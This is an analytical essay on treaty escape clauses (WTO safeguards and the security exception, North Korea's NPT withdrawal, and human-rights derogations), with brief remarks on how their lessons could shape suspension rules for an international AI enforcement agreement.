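Governments failed to agree on new safeguard rules in the trade negotiations of the 1970s but reached an agreement in the next round, which also created the WTO. The Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, was meant to bring governments back to open, temporary measures by making the clause easier to use and banning the alternatives.

| Part | Article XIX alone | With the 1995 Agreement |
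|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unforeseen developments, increased imports and serious injury | The Agreement lists increased imports and serious injury but omits unforeseen developments |
| Who judges it | The importing government, subject to complaints | A national authority that must investigate and publish its findings, subject to WTO rulings |
| Price | Compensation or retaliation | No retaliation for the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms |
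| Protected core | Other products, and equal treatment of suppliers by common understanding | Other products, and equal treatment by express rule, with an exemption for small suppliers in developing countries |
| Time limit | As long as necessary | Four years, extendable to eight, or ten for a developing country |
| Return to normal | The original commitment revives | Gradual loosening, followed by a waiting period before the next safeguard on the same product |

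The Agreement also bars governments from seeking or maintaining voluntary export restraints. The three-year period without retaliation rewards governments that keep their measures short.

By Bown's count, safeguard measures increased only slightly, from 18 between 1987 and 1994 to 20 between 1995 and 2000, although the lighter consequences of invoking the clause should have made it much more popular. The users also changed, with India imposing six of the 20 and the United States five, while Australia, Canada and the EU imposed none.

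### The return of "unforeseen developments"

In the first two WTO disputes over safeguards, South Korea, which had restricted dairy imports, and Argentina, which had restricted footwear imports, argued that the omission from the new trigger meant they no longer had to show unforeseen developments. The panels agreed. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, reversed them in rulings that took effect in January 2000. It held that a safeguard must satisfy both Article XIX and the new Agreement, and said it could not treat words in a treaty as meaningless.

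A government must show that an unforeseen development occurred and that it is logically connected to the rise in imports. In a case about American restrictions on lamb, the Appellate Body held that the national authority must give a "reasoned and adequate" explanation in the report it publishes before the measure takes effect, so government lawyers cannot supply one afterwards.

This requirement proved very hard for governments to satisfy. *‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US* (Zhou and Fang, 2023) reviewed every WTO safeguard dispute from 1995 to 2022 and found only one in which a government passed the test. Some authorities had ignored the requirement altogether. The US International Trade Commission did so in the lamb case because American law did not require it to consider whether developments were unforeseen.

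Other authorities named an event without explaining why nobody could have foreseen it. Argentina defended restrictions on preserved peaches by citing an exceptional Greek harvest and falling prices. Its authority had found the rise in imports unexpected, but the panel wanted to know why the events that caused it were unexpected. Ukraine made a similar mistake in a case about cars, as did the Dominican Republic and Indonesia in other cases.

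The United States and India came closer to showing that unforeseen developments had increased imports. When the United States restricted steel imports in 2002, it cited the Asian financial crisis, the collapse of the Soviet Union, a strong dollar and a strong American economy. The WTO panel accepted that negotiators in 1994 could not have foreseen this combination. But the US International Trade Commission had not used its data to show how these events increased imports of each steel product, and the Appellate Body upheld the ruling against the United States in November 2003. India later lost a steel case partly because most of the increase in its imports came from Japan and South Korea, while the events it cited had mainly occurred elsewhere.

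Safeguards also failed because the Appellate Body interpreted the injury rules strictly and required authorities to separate harm caused by imports from harm caused by other factors. By 2003 it had ruled against every safeguard it reviewed.

### The solar panel ruling of 2021

The exception was a dispute over American restrictions on solar cells and panels. The Commission wrote a ten-page supplementary report about unforeseen developments in that case. It argued that American negotiators had not expected China to support solar manufacturing as it did after joining the WTO, or Chinese factories to build far more capacity than their home market needed and export much of their output. It added that earlier American duties on Chinese panels had lost much of their effect when Chinese firms moved production to other countries.

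China replied that the Commission had neither identified the policies in question nor explained why they were unforeseen. The panel sided with the United States in September 2021. It let the Commission rely on findings in its own earlier reports on Chinese subsidies and did not require separate proof that each development had been unexpected.

Zhou and Fang think the panel was far too lenient. China had announced an industrial policy for energy in its 1986 five-year plan, and in the late 1990s it made solar power a priority for state support. Other governments worried enough about Chinese subsidies to negotiate special rules on them before China joined the WTO. American lawyers told the panel that the scale and speed of the expansion had been the real surprise, but the Commission's supplementary report did not make that argument.

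Governments could argue that a change was unforeseen because of its scale alone. That argument had succeeded in the hats case, and in 2022 another panel accepted the EU's claim that excess steel capacity had reached unforeseen levels. The solar ruling differed from earlier ones mainly in requiring less explanation from the national authority. China appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the ruling never took legal effect. Two panels returned to the stricter approach within months. The United States lost a case about washing machines because the Commission's report did not discuss unforeseen developments, and the EU lost its steel case because it had not shown how excess capacity and foreign trade barriers led to more imports into Europe.

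### Whether the test makes sense

Alan Sykes, a law professor, calls the trigger's conditions incoherent in *The safeguards mess* (Sykes 2003) and develops the argument in the 2004 article. The requirement that developments be "unforeseen" was easy to understand in 1947, because governments expected GATT to last only a few years before a new organization replaced it. It meant that a tariff cut had increased imports more than its negotiators expected. After several decades and many further rounds of negotiation, it is unclear whose expectations count, or as of what date.

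Dropping the requirement creates a different problem. The quantity of a product that a country imports is the difference between what its consumers buy and what its own firms produce at the going price. Suppose consumers buy 100 tonnes of steel and domestic mills produce 60, so imports are 40. If energy costs rise and the mills cut production to 45, imports rise to 55. The energy costs caused both the harm to the mills and the increase in imports. A cheaper foreign production method could also cause both higher imports and lower domestic output. In neither case are imports an independent cause, so Sykes considers it meaningless to ask whether they injured the industry. The original text avoided this problem because it traced the injury back to the tariff cut.

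Zhou and Fang defend the revived test on narrower grounds. The negotiators of the 1995 Agreement hardly discussed unforeseen developments, which does not prove that they meant to abolish the requirement. Mexico proposed including it and received no response, but the chairman of the negotiations also said that the new text would not amend Article XIX. On the test's difficulty, they argue that most governments failed because they had written little or nothing on the subject, and that even the better-prepared ones could have filled the gaps with more data. The long history of Chinese solar policy also shows that the passing of time does not make every event unforeseeable.

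Most of the losses came from governments failing to give reasons before they acted, which is a modest duty. This is a good answer to the complaint that no government could pass the legal tests, but it does not answer Sykes's objection about cause and effect, which also applies to the injury test. The revived "unforeseen developments" requirement could in principle restore the missing link to an outside event, but panels have asked only for a logical connection between events and imports. They have not asked what imports would have been if the government had never cut its tariff.

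If the test is so manageable, it is also odd that authorities were still leaving out the explanation twenty years after the Appellate Body demanded it. Perhaps they were careless, or perhaps losing did them little harm. WTO rulings do not require a government to repay duties it has already collected, so a country could obtain temporary protection even if it later lost the case. The American steel tariffs had been in place for well over a year when the final ruling came.

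For an AI enforcer, it would be worth copying the rule that a state must give its reasons in writing before a suspension, because this prevents the state from inventing a better excuse later. But the trigger for suspension would need to specify the cause more clearly than the trade rules do. A rise in violation notices, like a rise in imports, is a result that can have different causes. The notices might increase because the software is faulty or because cheating has increased, and only faulty software should justify a suspension.

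### Anti-dumping duties as the easier route

The 1995 Agreement prohibited voluntary export restraints, but governments could still use anti-dumping duties, which they already used far more often than safeguards. Bown reports that GATT members imposed 132 final anti-dumping measures in 1993 alone, nearly as many as all the Article XIX cases between 1947 and 1994. From 1987 to 1994 they imposed more than 700, compared with 18 safeguards. In the first three years of the WTO they imposed another 333.

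These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because one safeguard covers all suppliers while governments usually impose anti-dumping duties on one country at a time. Some of the duties also responded to genuine unfair pricing, but the gap is too large for either factor to explain fully.

Anti-dumping duties offer governments several advantages over safeguards. A government can aim them at particular countries without owing compensation. It can blame foreigners for unfair pricing, whereas using a safeguard amounts to admitting that the domestic industry cannot compete. It can also settle a case by persuading the exporter to raise its prices, which has much the same effect as a voluntary export restraint.

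Bown adds that even a legally dubious duty may be a better choice than a safeguard. If an exporting country complains to the WTO, the importing government can often settle by ending the duty and refunding what it collected, as Australia did in a dispute with Switzerland over coated paper. Since the penalty for misusing such a duty may be no worse than the consequences of using a safeguard properly, Bown concludes that reforming safeguards alone will achieve little. The World Bank paper *GATT experience with safeguards* (1998) makes a related point, calling GATT's many provisions for restricting imports "quite fungible".

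Strict rulings may have strengthened this preference for anti-dumping duties. Hoekman and Mavroidis (2023) argue in *Reassessing the safeguards mess* that WTO case law pushed governments towards more discriminatory restrictions and led the United States back to the managed trade that the 1995 Agreement was supposed to end. But the rulings can explain only part of the preference, because in Bown's figures governments already preferred anti-dumping duties well before the Appellate Body existed.

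### The surge of 2026

Governments have recently begun to use safeguards more again. They opened 4 investigations in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026). By June 2026 they had opened another 21, a pace that would beat the record of 34 set in 2002. The products ranged from Russian tinplate and tyre cases to Malagasy breakfast cereals, and the countries included infrequent users such as Australia, Canada and New Zealand. That autumn, the Philippines began investigating pork on 9 October, according to the WTO's *The Philippines launches safeguard investigation on pork* (2026), and the EU began investigating materials for composites on 23 November, according to the WTO's *EU launches safeguard investigation into certain composite input materials* (2026).

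The WTO's Committee on Safeguards met on 26 October 2026 and reviewed actions on 39 products, 11 of them steel or other metals. The WTO (2026) reports that 18 members had notified actions. Madagascar notified eight and South Africa five, while the members that have traditionally used safeguards most notified few. Switzerland said the agenda's 48 items on safeguard actions were the most in the committee's history.

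Investigations do not always lead to restrictions, so these numbers do not measure how much trade the new cases will affect. The causes of the increase are also uncertain. Rising Chinese exports are probably one cause, and governments may worry less about legal challenges now that the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals. But safeguard use had been low for most of the years since appeals stopped, so the loss of appeals cannot be the whole explanation.

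Governments have justified some of the largest recent restrictions on other legal grounds. At the committee's April meeting, the United States said its tariffs rested on GATT's security exception and were not safeguards, as Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products* (2026) reports. On that view, its trading partners had no right to retaliate under the safeguard rules. India said the tariffs were safeguards in substance.

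The EU's steel safeguard began in 2018 and expired in mid-2026, when it reached the eight-year maximum. In July the EU instead changed its underlying tariff commitments on steel, which GATT members may do permanently through renegotiation. At the October meeting, Japan said the change seemed intended to keep equivalent restrictions in place, and the EU replied that the new measure was not a safeguard. Japan and South Korea raised similar concerns about the United Kingdom, which had also changed its steel commitments after its safeguard expired.

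Governments have rarely abused Article XIX openly. They used it about three times a year under GATT, and even the Australian restrictions of the 1970s were a minor problem compared with the textile arrangements. But the clause's design only partly explains this, because governments that wanted longer or more selective protection had easier ways to get it. Even after the 1995 Agreement banned export restraints and allowed safeguards for three years without retaliation, most of these governments still chose anti-dumping duties. The steel case suggests that a deadline on suspending an AI enforcer could also fail if a state could demand a permanent cut in the enforcer's powers once the deadline passed. The deadline would need a rule that full enforcement resumes before any negotiation over a permanent cut begins.

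## Clauses that let a state judge its own emergency

The United States defended its steel tariffs under GATT's security exception, Article XXI, and so claimed to be free of the conditions that apply to safeguards. Article XXI leaves much of the decision to the government that invokes it. So does Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. For decades, governments rarely used either clause. When some later used them in ways that others thought improper, the treaties provided no effective remedy.

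### The words "which it considers"

Article XXI(b) of GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", even if the rest of the agreement forbids it, as long as the action falls under one of three headings. The first two cover nuclear materials and the trade in arms and military supplies, and the third covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The third works much like an escape clause because it depends on an emergency, but the article does not require the government to compensate other states or end the action by a deadline.

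Lawyers disagree about how much the words "which it considers" cover. On the narrowest reading, a government decides for itself only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. On the widest reading, it also decides whether a war or emergency exists, leaving a tribunal nothing to review. The United States defends the widest reading and says it has done so for more than 70 years.

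The negotiating record of 1947, which the WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) quotes at length, only partly supports this position. The American delegate said that a government must be free to determine its own security interests in wartime, but also warned against an exception broad enough to cover "measures which really have a commercial purpose". Australia asked whether a state harmed by a security measure could still bring a complaint. The American delegate replied that such a state could not claim a violation but should be able to seek redress of some kind. American negotiators therefore seem to have expected that a state might have to provide redress even for a justified use of the exception.

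### Decades of restraint

*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) traces the early uses of the exception. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and seventeen of the twenty-one governments present voted against referring the matter to a panel. In 1961 Ghana defended its boycott of Portuguese goods, a response to the conflict in Angola, by saying that each government was the sole judge of its own security needs, and nobody objected. Britain and its partners invoked the exception for their embargo on Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982, and the United States invoked it for its embargo on Nicaragua in 1985. Nicaragua obtained a panel, but the United States agreed to it only if the panel did not examine the security claim.

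Nearly all of these cases involved a war or a serious political conflict. The exception was Sweden, which restricted footwear imports in 1975, arguing that the decline of its shoe industry threatened its emergency planning. Other governments doubted this, and Sweden ended the quotas in 1977. In *Vital Interests and the Law of GATT*, Hahn (1991) warned that if a government may call a struggling industry essential to its security, Article XXI could become the easiest way to escape GATT's rules.

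Support for full self-judgment weakened over time. The European Community backed the American view in 1982, when its own embargo was at issue. In 1996 it brought a WTO complaint against American sanctions that affected Cuba's trading partners. The United States threatened to boycott the panel, and the two sides settled before the panel could rule. No panel interpreted the exception until 2019.

### Russia and Ukraine

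In 2016 Russia required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter Russian territory through Belarus, and it banned the transit of some goods. Ukraine complained to the WTO that September. Russia replied that the WTO panel had no power to review a security claim. It was reluctant to identify the emergency and instead posed a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour suffered unrest, lost control of its border and imposed sanctions. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the panel could not review the claim.

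The panel disagreed and wrote that invoking the exception does not shield a challenged measure from all scrutiny. It reasoned that the three headings exist to limit a government's discretion, which they could not do if the government alone decided whether they applied.

Under the panel's test, a tribunal first determines for itself whether there was a war or other emergency and whether the government took its measures during it. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a latent one, a period of heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough on their own. The government defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. The less the emergency resembles armed conflict, the more it has to explain. The measures must also be a plausible way to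 protect those interests, but the tribunal does not ask whether they were necessary or whether milder ones would have worked.

Russia passed this test and won the case, although the panel had rejected its argument against review. The UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as an armed conflict by December 2016, so the panel found even Russia's vague account "minimally satisfactory". WTO members adopted the panel's report on 26 April 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

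The panel also treated responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant. This makes the exception broader than the plea of necessity, which fails if the state contributed to the peril. Russia could invoke the exception because of the conflict that followed its own annexation of Crimea in 2014. A similar rule for an AI enforcer would let a state sabotage the system and then suspend it for being faulty.

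### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in June 2017. Qatar later complained that Saudi authorities were failing to protect the Qatari broadcaster beIN from beoutQ, a pirate service that Qatar's Government Communications Office said was based in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia invoked the WTO intellectual property agreement's security exception, which has the same wording as GATT's.

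In *Saudi Arabia* (2020), a WTO panel applied the test from the Russian case and accepted that an emergency existed. Saudi Arabia had effectively prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, and the panel accepted this as a plausible part of a policy of ending contact with Qataris. But it saw no connection between that policy and the failure to prosecute beoutQ, whose piracy also harmed companies from other countries. The plausibility requirement is therefore lenient, but a government can fail it even in a real emergency.

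Both governments claimed success. The Saudi Gazette emphasised the finding that an emergency existed. Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020, and Qatar pointed out that a government pleased with a ruling would have no reason to appeal it. There was no Appellate Body to hear the case, so the ruling never took effect. Qatar dropped the dispute in 2022, after the two countries had restored relations.

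### The steel and aluminium cases

In March 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium from most countries. The US Commerce Department had found that imports and excess capacity abroad were weakening the American economy, and that the country might lose mills it needed for defence and critical infrastructure (Raja 2022, *Trade*). China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a complaint.

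In December 2022 the same three panellists ruled against the United States in all four cases. According to Steel Market Update (2023), they held that excess capacity was not an emergency because its impact on international relations was not "critical or serious". The American claim failed at this first stage, so the panels did not have to consider whether the tariffs were a plausible way to protect American security.

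China had also argued that the tariffs were really safeguards. In a less noticed finding, the WTO panel on China's complaint held that the safeguard rules did not apply, because the United States had acted under Article XXI. In August 2023 another panel ruled against China for retaliating as though the tariffs were safeguards. A government that invokes the security exception can thus avoid the safeguard rules, including the retaliation they allow, even if the exception turns out not to justify its actions.

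The United States appealed in January 2023, again to an Appellate Body that had no members. In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute* (2023), Ambassador María Pagán explains that her country would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels". She also objected that the panels seemed to let a state act only after the damage was done. This concern is reasonable, since governments have to prepare for a war before it starts, but it is a weaker defence of these tariffs, which also applied to military allies such as Norway.

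### American reliance on the exception in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the United States raised these tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50 percent for most countries and used the same national-security law to tax imported cars, copper products and timber. Several trading partners proposed retaliation under the safeguard rules, but the United States rejected this at the WTO's safeguards meeting in April 2026. ABS News Service's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* (2026) reports that Brazil and China warned of the effects on the trading system and on supply chains.

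The month before, the United States had asked WTO members to settle the legal question in its favour by adopting an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions (*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, 2026). Under this interpretation, each government would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. If another government complained, a panel would only record that the exception had been invoked.

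The previous administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but it included a remedy for governments harmed by a security measure. They could bring a "non-violation" complaint, which seeks to restore the balance of a trade bargain without accusing anyone of breaking the rules. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares the two texts and examines whether that remedy is still available. The 2026 proposal's passage on security does not mention it.

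An authoritative interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members. After the ministerial conference in Cameroon that spring, the American ambassador, Barloon, said in *WTO General Council Meeting* (2026) that he was disappointed that members "could not deliver on key outcomes". In practice, the United States already has most of what it wants, because a government that loses a security case can still block the ruling by appealing it. The EU noted in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026) that the WTO has not guaranteed binding, two-stage dispute settlement since December 2019.

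### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the NPT gives each party the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the departing state, and the treaty gives nobody the task of checking its reasons. Because this is a withdrawal clause, the treaty does not provide for the state's return. Most of the clause's wording comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and some drafts of AI treaties now copy it.

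North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency demanded access to two more sites in February 1993. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and what it called the agency's bias. The treaty allows withdrawal only over extraordinary events related to its subject, and the United States, Britain and Russia, its depositaries, questioned whether North Korea's reasons qualified. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but did not declare the notice invalid.

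On 11 June, one day before the notice expired, North Korea held talks with the United States and said it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. A 1994 deal then froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003, North Korea revived its withdrawal and said it would take effect the next day because only one day of the original notice remained.

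Whether the withdrawal was valid depends partly on whether North Korea could suspend its 1993 notice. If it could, it left the treaty on 11 January 2003. But Article X does not mention suspending a notice. If the 1993 notice lapsed, North Korea had to give a new one and could not leave before April 2003. Some lawyers also doubt that a state can use the clause to escape the consequences of violations it has already committed.

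The parties never settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. At their meeting in spring 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that they would not have to decide. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it "retract" its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests that it was still a member. The Council also demanded that it "return" to the treaty, which suggests that it had left.

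For an AI agreement, the timing of North Korea's notice matters more than the legal puzzle. North Korea gave notice within weeks of the inspectors' demand to see more, and a state that expected an AI enforcer to expose it would have the same reason to give notice then. Pausing the notice period also cut the warning from three months to one day, so any notice period in an AI agreement should restart in full if a state pauses it.

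### The arguments for and against self-judgment

Governments have long refused to let others judge questions of survival. Hahn describes a 1903 arbitration treaty between Britain and France that excluded disputes affecting either country's vital interests, independence or honour. It became the model for more than a hundred treaty clauses. During the Falklands dispute, the American delegate argued that no country could take part in GATT if that meant giving up every non-military means of protecting its security. On this view, states would not sign a treaty without a self-judging clause.

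The United States also argues that review is futile, since no government will withdraw a measure it believes essential to its security just because a panel tells it to. This argument has some merit. The steel rulings did not remove the tariffs, and a ruling against North Korea would probably not have kept it from building a bomb. A tribunal that issues orders nobody will follow may also lose authority in ordinary cases.

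The main objection to such a clause is that only states' own restraint limits its use. Kho and colleagues warn that if more governments adopt the American reading, they could justify almost any measure by invoking security, until WTO rules no longer mattered. Hahn argues, more basically, that rules a state may set aside whenever they hurt its interests are hardly law.

The claim that states would not sign without such a clause is also doubtful. In 1947 Australia decided not to make a reservation to the exception after the American delegate assured it that consultation and redress would remain available. Many governments have since argued that panels may review security claims, and they remain in the WTO. They seem to need wide discretion over how to respond to an emergency, which the test in the Russian case gives them, rather than the sole right to decide that one exists.

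A possible compromise is to let the state judge its own emergency but allow the others to rebalance their trade concessions at once. This resembles Rosendorff and Milner's model, in which nobody has to check the emergency as long as the state using the clause accepts a penalty. It could work for tariffs, because countries can withdraw concessions of similar value. It would do little about nuclear weapons, since no trade concession would compensate South Korea for a nuclear-armed neighbour.

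### Why restraint lasted

Fear of setting a precedent was probably one reason. The British delegate supported the United States in 1949 but still urged governments not to take any step that might undermine GATT. A government that stretched the security exception could expect others to use the same argument against its own exports. Uncertainty also helped, because nobody knew until 2019 how a panel would rule, and both sides in the Cuban dispute had reason to prefer a settlement to a ruling.

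Some of the restraint came from self-interest. Governments that wanted to protect an industry could use anti-dumping duties or export restraints, so they had little need to claim an emergency. Most states had good reasons to stay in the NPT, since leaving would have brought suspicion and possibly sanctions, and might have led their neighbours to seek nuclear weapons. North Korea was already isolated and had less to lose.

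These restraints depended on circumstances rather than on the wording of the clauses, which did not change. A long record of responsible use is therefore weak evidence that a self-judging clause is safe, because states may not yet have had enough to gain from abusing it. The trading system survived the steel tariffs, and other governments had time to respond. But a single abuse of a self-judging suspension clause might destroy an AI agreement with a short breakout time.

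The test from the Russian case is a better model. An outside body could decide whether the AI enforcer had a fault, while each state kept some discretion over how to protect itself. But that body would have to work far faster than the WTO, whose panel ruled more than two and a half years after Ukraine complained.

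## Human-rights derogations in public emergencies

The emergency clause in the European Convention on Human Rights already divides the work in roughly this way. A government first decides whether it faces an emergency and how to respond, and an international court can later overrule it on both points. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main UN treaty on these rights, has a similar clause but a weaker reviewer. Governments have used both clauses for decades, and researchers have compared governments' declarations with how they then treated people. These comparisons give fairly direct evidence on whether a clause can restrain a government in an emergency.

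### What the two articles require

Britain proposed the derogation clause of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) in 1947. According to *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011), Britain argued that treaties did not strictly bind a state at war unless they provided otherwise, so a clause with conditions would restrain governments more than silence would. *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026) describes the negotiations that followed. The United States and the Netherlands preferred general limits on rights to a special clause for emergencies. France wanted to cover crises short of war, while others worried that nobody could define such crises. In 1952 the negotiators agreed that an emergency must threaten "the life of the nation". They also required governments to give reasons as well as notice, because governments had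 often abused emergency powers. The clause became Article 4 of the ICCPR, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights follows an early draft of it.

| Part | Article 4 of the ICCPR | Article 15 of the European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that the government has officially proclaimed | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
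| Who judges it | The government first; the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts, may review its decision | The government first; the European Court of Human Rights may overrule it |
| Price | None | None |
| Protected core | Seven rights, including life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion | Life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment |
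| Time limit | No fixed limit, but measures must remain strictly necessary | No fixed limit, but measures must remain strictly necessary |
| Return to normal | The government reports the date on which the derogation ends | The government reports that the measures have stopped and the Convention again applies in full |

Both articles also require a government's measures to be consistent with its other obligations under international law. A European state that has joined both treaties must therefore respect the rights that either treaty protects from suspension. The ICCPR also prohibits measures that discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

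According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a government cannot rely on Article 15 unless it gives official and public notice of its derogation. Notice may follow the measures, but it must come without avoidable delay. Twelve days was soon enough in one case, and three months was too late in another. A derogation also covers only the territory it names, so a government that derogates for one province cannot use it to justify arrests elsewhere.

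Neither article makes a government pay for using it, yet most governments in an emergency do not use it.

### Judging the emergency and the response separately

When somebody complains about an emergency measure, the Court first asks whether the measure would break the Convention in normal times. If it would, the Court asks whether there was an emergency and then whether the emergency strictly required the measure.

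It took this approach in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961). Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, for five months in 1957 without trial. The Court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, and accepted that Ireland faced one. It then ruled for Ireland, finding that ordinary law would not have been enough, that detainees had safeguards, and that the government had used its powers for their stated purpose.

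The Court has since accepted nearly every emergency that a government has claimed. It reasons that national authorities are closer to events than an international judge, so it gives them a "wide margin of appreciation", or considerable room for judgment. Governments' claims failed in two notable cases. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the new government. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court, found in 1969 that there had been no emergency to justify the derogation. Greece left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, within weeks. In 2021 the Court ruled that Armenia had not shown that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation, so it did not need to examine the measures Armenia had taken.

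The Greek government's claim of an emergency failed partly because its opponents contested it in detail. In the cases about Northern Ireland and south-eastern Türkiye, nobody disputed that there was an emergency. Some of the Court's apparent leniency may therefore reflect complainants' choice of arguments.

Britain's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows that a court can reject a derogation even when the emergency is real. Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners. ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) notes that Parliament abolished the scheme in 2005. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court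 agreed with the British judges on both points. It found that there had been an emergency, since a government does not have to wait for a disaster before it acts, but that the scheme made unjustified distinctions between citizens and foreigners.

The European Court also said it would disagree with a country's highest court on whether emergency measures were strictly necessary only if that court had misapplied Article 15 or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion. This gives national courts much of the responsibility for reviewing such measures. In the British case, the national courts were also much faster than the European Court, whose judgment came long after the detention scheme had ended.

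Türkiye derogated in July 2016, after a failed military coup. The Court accepted that the coup attempt had created an emergency, but it ruled against many of the measures that followed. Its 2018 judgments on two detained journalists, Mehmet Hasan Altan and Şahin Alpay, gave weight to the findings of Türkiye's own Constitutional Court and warned governments not to use an emergency as a pretext for limiting political debate. Other judgments dealt with more specific failings:

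- Osman Kavala, a businessman and activist, was in detention under an ordinary law that required evidence of a strong suspicion. The emergency had not changed that law, so the derogation could not excuse the lack of evidence.
- Turkish courts had stretched the idea of catching someone in the act so that the authorities could detain judges without first lifting their immunity. The Court found that this undermined legal certainty.
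- An emergency decree allowed employers in the public sector to dismiss staff quickly. The Court was prepared to accept this, but not the failure of Turkish courts to examine a dismissed man's arguments properly.
- A man convicted of insulting the president had no sufficient connection to the emergency.

These rulings show that the Court can examine measures closely even when it readily accepts that an emergency exists. But the rulings came slowly, and Türkiye kept Kavala in prison after the 2019 judgment in his case.

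The condition that derogations be consistent with a state's other international obligations rarely decides a case, but it did in 2024. Türkiye had detained Aydın Sefa Akay, a judge on a UN criminal tribunal, and the European Court of Human Rights found the measures inconsistent with Türkiye's obligations on diplomatic immunity. The August 2026 version of the Court's *Article 15* lists this case and none later than 2024.

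Reviewers would have less reason to defer to a state about whether the grounds for suspending an AI enforcer exist. A government may well know more than a foreign judge about a rebellion on its own territory, but it has no such advantage in deciding whether a shared system has misread a meter, provided that the reviewers can see the system's records.

### Who derogates, and why

Hafner-Burton and colleagues collected notices of derogation under the ICCPR, the European Convention and the American Convention on Human Rights, and matched them with data on emergencies from 1976 to 2007. Their records for the American Convention are incomplete before 2001. They count 586 derogations by 33 states in 232 country-years (one country in one year).

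Peru accounts for 264 of the derogations, or 45 percent. Its constitution limits an emergency to 60 days, so every renewal led to another notice, and Peru filed an average of 16.5 a year from 1983 to 1992. Counted by years instead of notices, the United Kingdom ranks first with 28 and Peru second with 21. The total also includes derogations that simply remained in force. Israel has 17 in the table, although it has relied on a single open-ended derogation since 1991.

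To find out why only some states derogate, the researchers used US State Department reports to identify emergencies. They found 1,193 country-years in which a state had an emergency and belonged to at least one of the three treaties. States derogated in only about a fifth of those country-years.

In separate models, being a stable democracy and having courts that could rule on the executive's actions each roughly doubled the odds that a state would derogate. States with both features were the most likely to do so. Stable democracies whose courts lacked this power were not clearly different from undemocratic or unstable states with similarly weak courts, which suggests that elections alone do not lead governments to derogate.

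Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute this pattern to the effect of a notice on domestic judges and voters. Suppose a government facing riots announces that it will restrict public meetings in one region for twelve months. By giving notice, it makes its claim of an emergency more credible and signals that the restriction is lawful and temporary, so judges and voters are more likely to tolerate it. They can also check the government's actions against the notice, and its opponents can cite the notice if it restricts meetings in another region or for longer than twelve months. A government that does not fear judges or voters gains little from giving notice and may draw attention to abuses it would rather hide.

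The content of the notices supports this explanation. Stable democracies were more likely to identify the rights they had suspended and to say for how long. Where courts could review the executive, the share of notices that gave a duration was about 30 percentage points higher. Whether a state derogated did not clearly depend on how many human-rights treaties it had joined, on a recent move towards democracy, or on aid and trade from the United States and the European Union.

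The study is good evidence of which states give notice, but weaker evidence of why. Its measure of courts covers only their power to review the executive, not whether they use it. States with strong courts may also have lawyers and officials who routinely file the required documents, even if no minister is thinking about voters.

States that had derogated recently were also much more likely to do so again, and the probability fell as time passed. Part of this result comes from how derogations lasting several years are counted in the data. The pattern is still a problem for the theory, since voters and judges should lose patience with a government that keeps renewing the same emergency.

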